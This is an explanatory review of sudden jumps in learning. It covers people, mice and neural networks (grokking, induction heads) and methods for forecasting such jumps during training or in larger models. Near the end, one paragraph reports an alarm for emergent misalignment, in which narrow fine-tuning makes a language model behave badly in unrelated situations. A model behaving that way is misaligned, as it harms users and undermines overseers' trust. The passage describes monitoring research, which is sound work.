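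People who kept watching the movement were close to the limit of their accuracy on the hardest trials. Only those who found the colour rule got past this level, which made it a plateau for them rather than an asymptote. Their improvement resembles a jump partway through training more than it resembles grokking, because they were still making mistakes on the trials they practised.

The networks received a much simpler version, with one number for movement and one for colour. The researchers adjusted the movement signal so that each network was about as accurate as one particular person before colour became useful.

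### Who switched suddenly?

Afterwards, 57 of the 99 people said they had used colour. A network can't answer a questionnaire, so the researchers needed a definition based on scores alone. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each learner's accuracy on the hardest trials:

accuracy = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(t − t_s)))

Accuracy rises from y_min to y_max, and it rises fastest at time t_s. The parameter m sets how abrupt the rise is, and the slope at t_s is m(y_max − y_min)/4.

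Noisy scores can rise steeply by chance, so the researchers gave the task to another 20 people, for whom colour never became useful. A person in the main experiment counted as a sudden switcher only if their scores rose more steeply than those of all 20 controls. A network's scores likewise had to rise more steeply than those of all 99 control networks.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched suddenly | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
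| Average wait after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Accuracy on hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

The wait before switching varied widely in both groups, with no typical length. Many people switched within a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds.

With only 20 controls, about one person in 21 would pass the test by chance without ever using colour. That is at most about five of the 99 people, so chance can't explain why 49 passed. But the test disagreed with people's own reports in 28 cases. Ten of the 49 who passed did not say they had used colour, and 18 who said they had did not pass, perhaps because they began using it gradually.

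The switching did not depend on struggling with faint movement. A substantial number of people still switched in two further experiments, one without feedback and one in which the hardest trials came late.

### A weight behind a gate

The network multiplies each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate:

output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

Here x is an input, w its weight and g its gate, with m for movement and c for colour. A positive output means one key and a negative output the other. After each trial, training adjusts the weights and gates to reduce:

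loss = ½(output − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

The correct answer, y, is +1 or −1, and λ, set at 0.07, is the strength of a penalty on open gates.

While colour is random, this penalty keeps the colour gate almost shut. The colour weight has no penalty, and the researchers added a little random noise to every update, so the weight drifts and can grow large without affecting any answers. When colour first became useful, the networks that would later switch had colour gates as close to zero as the other networks did, but their colour weights averaged 1.2, compared with 0.4 in the others.

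This difference matters in the loss formula. The colour input had an average strength of 0.22, so if the output falls short of the right answer by 0.5, the push to open the colour gate is 0.22 × 0.5 × the colour weight. The penalty pushes to close it.

| Colour weight | Push to open the gate | Pull from this penalty | Pull from a squared penalty, gate at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
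| 1.2 | 0.132 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

At a weight of 0.4, the pull is stronger and the gate stays shut unless noise changes the balance. At 1.2, the gate opens, and the two numbers then speed up each other's growth, as in Saxe's two-layer network. This makes the switch sudden even though each correction is small.

The last column shows why the type of penalty matters. The network's L1 penalty pulls equally hard however small the gate is. An L2 penalty, the squared kind used in weight decay, almost vanishes when the gate is nearly shut, so even a small colour weight can open it. Networks with an L2 penalty or no penalty lacked the long, varied waits and the split between those that switched and those that didn't, though the L2 networks still improved abruptly. Both kinds did better at the task because they started using colour sooner.

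Before the rule began, colour did not predict the correct key, so the hidden colour weights that Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge" contained no knowledge of the rule. Networks that happened to have large colour weights were just quicker to learn the rule later. Hidden learning of the rule began only once colour became useful. Within five trials, the corrections to the colour gate were already larger in the networks that would eventually switch.

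The researchers tested the head start by giving 99 new networks the average weights of the switchers. The share of networks that made sudden switches rose from 46 to 71 per cent. No network switched without noise in its updates, and all of them switched when there was enough noise. Adding noise only to the colour weight and gate was enough to produce switches, while adding it only to the movement weight and gate had little effect. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

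The colour weight could therefore serve as an early warning of a sudden switch. If the weights in each group followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.8 would flag about three-quarters of the networks that later switched and about one in eleven of the others. The warning would come an average of 175 trials before the switch. But this threshold would flag every network with raised weights, and 29 per cent of those did not switch suddenly.

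### How much the match proves

The similar totals of 49 and 46 are weaker evidence than they look, because the share of networks that switch depends on the noise, which can move it anywhere from none to all, and on the penalty, which the researchers set arbitrarily. They also chose the learning rate to match people's average learning speed and fitted the movement signal to people's accuracy, so the agreement on speed and accuracy is partly by design. The varied waits and the split into two groups are better evidence, because the researchers did not fit them person by person.

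The model also does not predict which people will switch, since a network matched to a person who switched was no more likely to switch than any other network. The people were a selected group, because the researchers had excluded 96 others who did not learn the movement rule well enough.

A two-input network leaves out most of what makes the puzzle hard for a person, who could pay attention to the dots' number, speed or position, or to patterns in the order of the answers. The researchers also trained networks with a hidden layer of 48 units, and 18 per cent of these switched late and suddenly. The effect therefore doesn't require the simplest design, but it was much less common in the larger networks.

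People and networks could behave alike for different reasons. A person might gather evidence about colour until it passes a threshold, as Gallistel proposed for animals learning about a signal. Or they might think "maybe it's the colour" and test the idea on the next few trials. Either process could produce a late, sudden switch in some people and none in others. But the networks switched suddenly with only small corrections, a penalty and some noise, so such a switch doesn't require the special mechanism for insight that some psychologists had thought necessary.

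### Colour in the brain before the switch

Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues (2015), in *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts*, scanned the brains of 36 people doing an earlier version of the task. Participants judged which corner of a frame was nearest to a patch of red or green squares. After about ten minutes, the patch's colour began to indicate the correct key. On some trials the patch was exactly in the middle, so people's answers showed whether they were using colour.

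Eleven people abruptly switched to using colour, at widely different times. They slowed down before switching, as the children did before discovering a way of adding. About six others noticed the rule but did not use it, and the rest never noticed it.

The researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether the patch was red or green. In the people who later switched, it could do so from visual areas over the experiment as a whole. In the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in choosing between actions, colour became detectable about five minutes before the switch, while these people were still answering by position.

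Schuck and colleagues used this signal to tell future switchers from the others with 73 per cent accuracy about one block, or 84 trials, before the switch. That accuracy is modest, since a forecast that nobody would switch would have been right for 25 of the 36 people, or 69 per cent, though it would have missed every switch. The main analysis also aligned the scans to switches the researchers had already identified, but they found a difference between the groups in a separate analysis that ignored when people switched.

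The signal probably didn't just show that people had noticed the rule and were waiting to use it, because their own estimates of when they noticed it were close to the time they switched. Memory could have distorted these estimates, so the researchers stopped another nine people soon after their switch and asked them. These people also said they had noticed the rule close to the switch, and three of them said they had noticed it only because they had already started using it.

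These results partly fit the gated network. Information about colour reached people's visual areas all along, much as it reached the network's input, but did not control their answers until later. However, opening the network's gate immediately gives colour some influence on the output, whereas in people, information about colour appeared in the prefrontal cortex minutes before it affected their choices. Schuck and colleagues speculate that people were using this region to try out the new strategy internally, and the network has no such stage.

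Rats show a similar order of events. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, found that when rats chose a new strategy for themselves, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed before their behaviour did.

The network model also suggested an experiment on people. During sleep, connections between brain cells may weaken overall, which loosely resembles a penalty on weights. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues therefore gave people a 20-minute nap partway through the dot task in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments* (2025). They analysed 68 people who had not found the colour rule before the nap. Those who reached N2, a deeper stage of sleep, were more likely to find it afterwards, while the lightest stage made no clear difference.

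The researchers had predicted the reverse, because an earlier study with a number puzzle had found that light sleep helped and N2 did not. The slope of the brain's electrical spectrum during the nap also predicted who would find the rule, even after accounting for the stage of sleep they reached. But this is weak support for the model, because nobody knows how that slope relates to a penalty in a network. The researchers counted anyone who scored above 85 per cent on the hardest trials at the end as having found the rule, so the nap may have helped people find it without making their discovery more sudden.

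### Other shared tasks

People and networks can also learn the parts of a task in the same order. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature worked for most bees, and both people and small networks learned those bees sooner than the exceptions. The published curves average over many people and 1,000 training runs, so they can't show whether individual learners jumped. Other comparisons address different questions. For example, Peck et al. (2026) studied how people and recurrent networks learn visual associations that change without warning.

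The best evidence on individual plateaus comes from mice. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or the right. The task stayed the same from the first day, so increasing difficulty could not have caused any plateaus. Accuracy at first stayed around 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Thirty mice reached 70 per cent, typically after 19 days.

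During this flat stretch, the mice began to respond faster when a pattern appeared than when none did, even though the side it was on still didn't affect their choices. Around the same time, the patterns began to trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in one part of the brain. When the researchers suppressed its release there throughout training in five other mice, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, so the dopamine signal contributed to the learning.

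A network with two layers of adjustable weights reproduced the initial plateau, but a version with one layer did not. Liebana and colleagues attribute the difference to saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the average correction is zero even though better settings lie nearby. Learning slows near a saddle point and can stay slow for a long time. Some simulated learners never escaped, and they behaved like mice that favoured one side but never learned to use the patterns.

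Mice that favoured the right in the early days of training also usually came to rely more on patterns on the right weeks later, turning left when they saw none there. This early preference helps predict which strategy a mouse will use, but not when its accuracy will jump.

The researchers compared several designs of the model, and a version with every input connected to every hidden unit did not reproduce the mice's behaviour. The one-sided strategies therefore depended on the model's wiring as well as its two layers.

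### Do overtrained mice grok?

None of these learners had mastered the task before improving. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) looked for something closer to grokking in another team's recordings of four mice. The mice learned to tell a target smell, a mixture of three chemicals, from hundreds of others. They mastered this after eight days, but their training continued for another 18 days.

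The mice's behaviour hardly changed during the extra days, but activity in a brain area that processes smells did. A computer program became better at detecting from this activity whether a mouse was smelling the target. The researchers also found the boundary that best separated the target trials from the others and measured its distance from the closest 1 per cent of trials. That distance grew, so even the most confusable smells became easier to tell apart.

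After the extra training, the mice were tested on new smells that shared one chemical with the target. Mice with more extra training tended to do better. But nobody had tested them on new smells earlier, so there is no learning curve to show whether they improved suddenly. They may have improved gradually, or may already have been good at new smells by day eight.

Kumar and colleagues found a late jump in a small network trained on an imitation of the task. It had almost finished learning its training smells after 1,000 passes through them, and its accuracy on new smells rose abruptly during the next 8,000. Both the mice and the network kept changing internally after mastery, but only the network is known to have jumped.

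Even the evidence of internal change is weak. The recordings covered about 20 neurons a day. In one mouse, the brain's responses to the target smell and the other smells became slightly less distinct by one measure. The researchers also dropped several days of unreliable data from another mouse. They call their findings "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Kumar and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a mouse might keep changing after it has mastered a task. First, brain activity uses energy, which might act like weight decay. Second, the mice still made occasional mistakes. Third, brains may keep learning from uncertainty even when the answer is right, which would resemble the tiny remaining loss that keeps some networks learning. All three are speculative, but they suggest that an animal may still have something to learn even when it performs a task perfectly.

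Continued learning might also explain why, in some experiments, animals trained well past mastery adapted faster when researchers swapped the right and wrong answers. Psychologists dispute how general this effect is. Kumar and colleagues propose that extra training improves an animal's internal features, which it can reuse for the reversed task. In their simulation, a trained network learned the reversed task faster than an untrained one. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra training, because a network that had only just mastered the task might have done equally well.

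### A shared word

The word "grok" comes from a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein and means to understand something completely. Machine-learning researchers borrowed it, so its use for both people and networks isn't evidence that they learn the same way, and a sceptic can reasonably treat the comparison as a loose analogy.

People usually have relevant knowledge before they suddenly understand a problem. They may see that it resembles something familiar, and a short explanation can save them hours of practice. At the end of the dot experiment, for example, the researchers told everyone to use colour. The networks that grok arithmetic usually start from random weights, without any earlier training.

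Some human learning relies on repetition. A reader may see a foreign word several times before the sentences it appears in together make its meaning clear. Each new sentence gives the reader more evidence, while a grokking network improves without any new examples.

The comparison is more plausible for continued learning after mastery than for a moment of understanding. Baraniuk made the former comparison in Communications of the ACM, where he suggested that long repetition might lead to stable expertise. The smell experiment gives his suggestion some support.

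Kumar and colleagues propose testing whether animals grok by mixing a few unfamiliar smells into each day's trials, from the first day of training until well after mastery. These smells would be too rare to teach the mice much, but would provide the missing learning curve for unfamiliar smells. If the mice grok, their accuracy on these smells should stay low after they master the familiar ones and then rise much later.

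## Can a jump within one training run be seen coming?

The colour weight in Löwe's networks could warn of a sudden switch, but only if an observer knew which weight to watch. Most other proposed warning signs for networks were also identified in hindsight, but a few researchers have since defined a warning rule in advance and tested it on new runs, including runs that never jump.

### Patterns in the training log

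The cheapest place to look is the training loss, which engineers record anyway. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, noticed that the loss of networks that later grokked tended to oscillate early in training. They measured this by removing the slow trend from the loss curve and adding up the squares of what remained:

energy = ∫ L(t)² dt

L(t) is what is left of the loss at step t. Doubling the size of the oscillation multiplies the energy by four.

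They trained small transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A map of the energy over the first 400 steps resembled a map of accuracy on new examples at step 10,000. If the resemblance is reliable, an engineer could abandon an unpromising run after 4 per cent of the steps. The maps included runs that hadn't grokked, but comparing them doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it sets no threshold for predicting that a run will grok. The runs also differed in their settings, which an engineer already knows, and high learning rates increased the oscillation without leading to grokking. At best, the method can predict whether a network will grok, but not when it will happen.

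*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) reports a stricter test, using an alarm for loss spikes, a related event in which a network suddenly gets worse. The alarm was based on the size of the corrections to the weights and how often their recent pattern nearly repeated an earlier one. The researchers set the threshold on one group of runs, allowing two false alarms per 10,000 steps. On other runs, the alarm caught 20 of 23 spikes, with 2.4 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Researchers can therefore use ordinary training logs to anticipate some sudden events, though spikes may be easier to anticipate than new abilities.

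Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, set a similar test for grokking. They recorded the probability that a small transformer gave to the right answer on each of 100 training examples. Over short stretches of training, they fitted a linear rule for how the spread of these probabilities changed from step to step. The rule's error rises when training stops following a simple pattern. They tried several alarms on 17 new runs, five of which grokked.

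| Alarm sounds when the error is | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its usual level | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle alarm sounded in ten of the 17 runs, and four of those ten grokked, so an alarm raised the chance of grokking only from 29 per cent to 40 per cent. On another group of seeds, the same alarm hardly ever sounded and missed every grokking run. Yet the signal ranked the original 17 runs well. When a run that grokked was paired with one that didn't, the grokking run had the higher score in about 93 per cent of pairs. Ranking finished runs is evidently much easier than choosing a threshold that will work on new ones.

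### Warnings from the loss landscape

Other signals come from the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the weights is a place on a map and the loss there is its height. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured how freely the weights could vary without raising the loss. If V is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the current one, then for small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor:

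V ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², reducing ε to a quarter of its value also reduces the area where the loss is below ε to a quarter, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y doesn't affect it, so the area falls only to a half and λ is 0.5.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with 3 million weights. Flat stretches in λ divided the training into five stages, most of which matched changes in what the model could do. Previous-token heads formed in one stage, and induction heads, which use them to continue repeated strings, formed in the next. But the researchers found the flat stretches by smoothing the whole curve after training had ended, and they made no forecasts. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) studied spectral signals using heat capacity, a measure borrowed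 from physics. According to Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), they report warning signs in four settings but likewise give no lead times or false-alarm rates.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, did set a threshold. Xu's signal, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of training examples matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu trained on batch A and then batch B, went back, and trained on B and then A:

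defect = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|η g_A| × |η g_B|)

θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after each order, g_A and g_B are the slopes of the loss on the two batches, and η is the step size. Suppose there is a single weight that starts at 1, and η is 0.1. The slope for batch A equals the weight, and the slope for batch B is always 1. Training on A first takes the weight to 0.9 and then 0.8, while training on B first takes it to 0.9 and then 0.81. The difference of 0.01, divided by 0.1 × 0.1, gives a defect of 1. If both slopes were constant, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be 0.

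The defect gives a warning when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. In SCAN, one of Xu's tasks, the model turns commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. The defect gave a warning before grokking in 11 of 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and never reached the threshold in the other. On a second task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Xu lists a warning before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked, though elsewhere in the paper Xu counts 14.

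Some warnings came after only 3 per cent of the time to grokking, but such early warnings were little help in predicting when it would happen. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500. One grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. For SCAN, Xu fitted an equation to the lead times:

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18

Here t is the step at which the network groks, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because lead time is t minus the step of the alarm, and the alarm usually came so early that lead time was nearly equal to t.

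Lead time also depends on what counts as grokking. For one seed on the bracket task, the lead time is 2,700 steps if grokking means staying at 98 per cent accuracy for three checks, but 400 steps if it means first reaching 95 per cent.

Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them grokked. But a false positive is a warning with no jump after it, so the lack of grokking doesn't show that there were none. Xu's earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), is more informative because it includes two arithmetic tasks that the networks never learned to generalise. On those tasks, the defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its starting level. It rose more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early in training, when a warning would be useful. Xu concludes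 that the rise is "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking.

### Structure that forms without a jump

A more direct approach is to look for the structure that a network will need. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured how well a network's internal states grouped new examples by correct answer, dividing the distance between groups by the spread within them. It counted a rise to 2.5 times the ratio's level at step 3,000 as a warning. In eight runs on modular multiplication, this warning came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking, with an average of 950. The total size of the weights, another proposed signal, did not fall far enough to trigger its own warning until about 450 steps after grokking.

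All eight runs grokked, so they can't show whether the method gives false alarms. The method also needs the correct answers to examples outside the training set. Anyone who has those answers can also plot the test loss, which may start to fall before accuracy jumps.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested a warning signal that can be computed without the correct answers. Nanda's team had found that networks that grok modular addition come to represent numbers as waves. Mehendale and Chopra therefore scored how closely each unit's weights followed a single wave. Random weights score about 0.02 to 0.03, and a pure wave scores 0.5. The score rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that memorised their examples and never generalised. In a simpler kind of network, it gave a false alarm even in five runs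 trained on randomly shuffled answers, which contain no rule to find.

The measure therefore tracked training progress whether or not a jump was coming, even though it was based on the method that successful networks use. A second sign, the narrowing of weight matrices to a few important directions, came too late to predict the jump because it was fastest about 900 steps after the transformers grokked.

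### A forecast from the training settings

Someone who knows how an ability depends on the training settings can make a forecast before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained transformers on web text and varied two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of passages in each training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each passage. They also used public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights. Induction heads formed after about U steps:

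U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the equation predicts that induction heads will form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps needed by 23 per cent but raises the amount of text needed by 55 per cent. Model size made no significant difference.

Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of settings with different seeds, and the times varied little between seeds. But a correlation across such a wide range of settings can be high even when individual predictions are fairly inaccurate.

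Longer passages made induction heads form earlier here, but later in Muşat's simplified transformer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that a longer passage makes the right token harder to find but, in natural text, also gives the network more words and more repetition at each step.

The settings and the text can also determine whether the heads form at all. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, they never did. Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token that had already appeared came up again (F) and how often the same token followed it as before (R). Induction heads formed only above a boundary of roughly:

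R = 0.156 × F^-0.378

If 10 per cent of tokens are such repeats, the same token must follow about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent if only 1 per cent are. A forecast like this gives the longest possible lead time but is the same for every seed.

### A forecast for each run

Howe tried to predict differences in when runs with identical settings jump, which such an equation can't do. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language full of repeated strings, changing only the seed. A run counted as having jumped when its advantage on repeated strings reached 2 nats on two checks in a row. An advantage of 2 nats means making the right token about seven times as probable. The 30 runs jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

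The alarm for the previous-token head went off when a score for how strongly any first-layer head attended to the previous token reached 0.10. It went off before the jump in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training. Runs with earlier alarms jumped earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it sounded 25 steps after the jump, even though Howe had chosen the best threshold after seeing the results. The alarm was detecting the jump as it began, which can produce as high a rank correlation as forecasting it, so Howe argues that researchers should always report lead time as well. The slight copying ability that appeared before the jump did not help predict its timing (rank correlation −0.03).

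Howe used 15 of the runs to forecast that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right for all of the other 15. Someone who knew only the results of earlier runs could have predicted the jump to within a range of about 1,750 steps, and the alarm narrowed that range to 300.

He then published the rule and applied it, unchanged, to new runs. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

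### An alarm that sounds for the wrong reason

To count false alarms, Howe did training runs in which induction could not develop. Ten used text without repeated strings, and five used networks with only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of these 15 runs, or in six more that accompanied the tests on new settings.

This result was less reassuring than it looked, because the previous-token heads that Howe had expected to set off the alarm never formed in the ten runs without repetition. In that language, the previous token was useful only for continuing repeated strings. So he designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the previous one, which would make the head useful even without induction. In ten blocked runs with this language, the alarm sounded in all ten, as early as step 650.

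He fixed the alarm by combining two signals. The new alarm goes off only if the same check finds that the previous-token head has formed and that the network does slightly better on repeated strings. Neither signal is enough alone, because the head can form for another purpose, and in two runs the slight advantage appeared temporarily without an immediate jump. In the language designed to fool the original alarm, the new one did not go off in any of the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that did jump, it went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand and put the runs in exactly the right order.

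Across all of Howe's tests, the combined alarm never sounded in 33 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These runs were also blocked deliberately. A run that fails without being blocked, like the small Pythia models that never learned to continue a repeated string, might look much more like one that is about to jump.

### When the jump follows

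The forecast of a jump about 975 steps after the alarm stopped working when Howe changed how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had nearly the same effect. But the gap stayed roughly in proportion to the whole wait. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to the jump, and in half of them the figure was between 0.825 and 0.865. This gives a new rule:

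step of the jump ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 means a jump at about step 5,950, and one at step 15,000 means a jump at about step 17,850.

Howe found this rule by looking back at finished runs, so he tested it on five new ones with a different learning rate. He predicted that the jump would come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step number of the alarm, and it did in all five. But that range is wide, covering 1,375 steps for an alarm at step 5,500, compared with 300 under the original rule. Five runs are also very few. A forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time would get all five right about one time in six.

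Nobody knows why the figure is about 0.84. Howe suggests that things the network could learn compete to shape its weights, which would lengthen the whole process in proportion. The previous-token head may be more a marker of progress than the last obstacle, since Singh's networks stalled for about as long when they were given that head's correct attention pattern from the start.

### Alarms that failed

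Howe developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, where they performed much worse. The networks learned either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. On digits, an alarm that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay between memorising and generalising, with very few false alarms. The median warning fell to zero when Howe then tested the alarm on runs with controlled weight size. The alarm used weight size to rule out false alarms, but in these runs weight size no longer indicated whether a network was ready to generalise.

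A simpler alarm, based only on what the network represented, still gave thousands of steps of warning after this change, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that resembled grokking but never reached it. The best compromise added a limit on weight size, taken from earlier experiments on what causes grokking, and gave 12,400 steps of warning. This limit, based on knowledge of the cause, carried over to the new conditions better than a threshold fitted to past runs.

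On modular arithmetic, no alarm was useful when false alarms were limited to 5 per cent. Some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their jumps. Thresholds fitted to one task, arithmetic or digits, did not work on the other.

A probe that needed no correct answers also failed. It looked like the best alarm in Howe's first test, where it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms when he tried it on new runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting the changes he had made to training to speed up or delay grokking.

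### From small networks to large models

Howe used public checkpoints to test whether the previous-token head also comes first in models other people had trained. In Pythia, the head had formed by 1.07 billion tokens of training, when the models could barely continue a repeated string. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they could do so easily. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo. In the second, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability at 21 billion, but there were no checkpoints in between, so the actual gap could have been much shorter. All these models eventually gained the ability, so they can't show whether the head sometimes forms without the ability following.

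*PolyPythias* (2025) provides Pythia runs that differ only in seed, like those Baherwani's team studied. This weakens Howe's argument that public models can't test forecasts for individual seeds because there is only one run for each combination of settings. The spacing of the checkpoints may be a larger obstacle. If the checkpoints are as far apart as in the original Pythia models, most of these runs will form induction heads between the same two checkpoints, and we won't be able to tell which run formed them first.

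The successful forecasts all concern one ability, and Howe made them for two-layer networks that learned artificial languages. They relied on a precursor that earlier researchers had identified by studying the internals of trained networks. For most abilities, nobody knows which precursor to watch for. A company training a single large model also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe thinks companies could create blocked runs by removing the training material that an ability needs, though for a broad ability it may be hard to know what to remove.

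An alarm can help catch a change quickly even when no precursor is known. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly in unrelated situations. A statistical model estimated the rate of bad behaviour at each checkpoint, and the alarm went off when the estimate reached 6 per cent. Among 24 runs that crossed this level, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in four, so the median lead was zero. It never went off in a run that stayed harmless. An engineer could use it to stop training soon after a model went wrong, but would rarely get advance warning.

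## Can a jump in the next model be predicted?

Howe's alarms work only once a network is in training. A developer planning a larger model would like a forecast before training starts, based on existing models. But if those models all score zero on a task, their scores show no trend to extend. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get more information out of weak models.

### Counting rare successes

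A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always look as if it can't solve it at all. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured such low success rates by drawing random answers to each question and checking them until one or two had passed or the model had made 100,000 attempts. In that many attempts, even a model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time.

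Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast how the largest would perform. They expected success rates to follow the same formula that Schaeffer's team had used for whole answers, with constants fitted to the smaller models. They first fitted one curve to each whole test. They then fitted a separate curve to each question, because a model may master the easy questions while still failing nearly all the hard ones.

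| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best forecast was almost exact, and the worst was off by about 20 per cent. But the forecasts extrapolated only a short way. Hu and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much computation to train as the next largest. That model still failed 94 per cent of the programming problems, so the forecasts covered the slow start of the curve and not a jump.

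The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide rare real successes. It also had trouble with eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that a task's need for several reasoning steps would not explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task, so progress should slow relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task and that its success depends on the best one. The table shows, with invented figures, how this could mislead a forecaster.

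| Relative model size | Success rate of circuit A | Success rate of circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 61% |

In the smallest model, circuit B succeeds about twice in a billion attempts, too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to reveal it. A forecaster who extended circuit A's curve would predict that the largest model scores about 4 per cent, not 61. Hu and colleagues found that curves based on two circuits fitted the accelerating tasks well, but they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

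### Fine-tuning as a preview

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

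They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public language model, and fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples. They then plotted accuracy against the loss each checkpoint had reached before fine-tuning, and found the point where accuracy began to rise. This point followed the equation:

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose k is 0.07, α is 1 and C is 1.6. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the ability appears at a loss of 2.24, with 1,000 at 2.08, and with 100 at 1.92. A model that only sees five examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, should gain the ability at a loss of about 1.71. Since developers can predict the loss of a larger model quite well, they can estimate how large a model they would need.

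Snell and colleagues fitted the equation using only the version with 3 billion weights, then checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have forecast successfully. The lead was 4.3 times the training computation for the MMLU exam questions, 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. The mathematics figure is slightly too high, because a later forecast, made with more data, narrowly failed.

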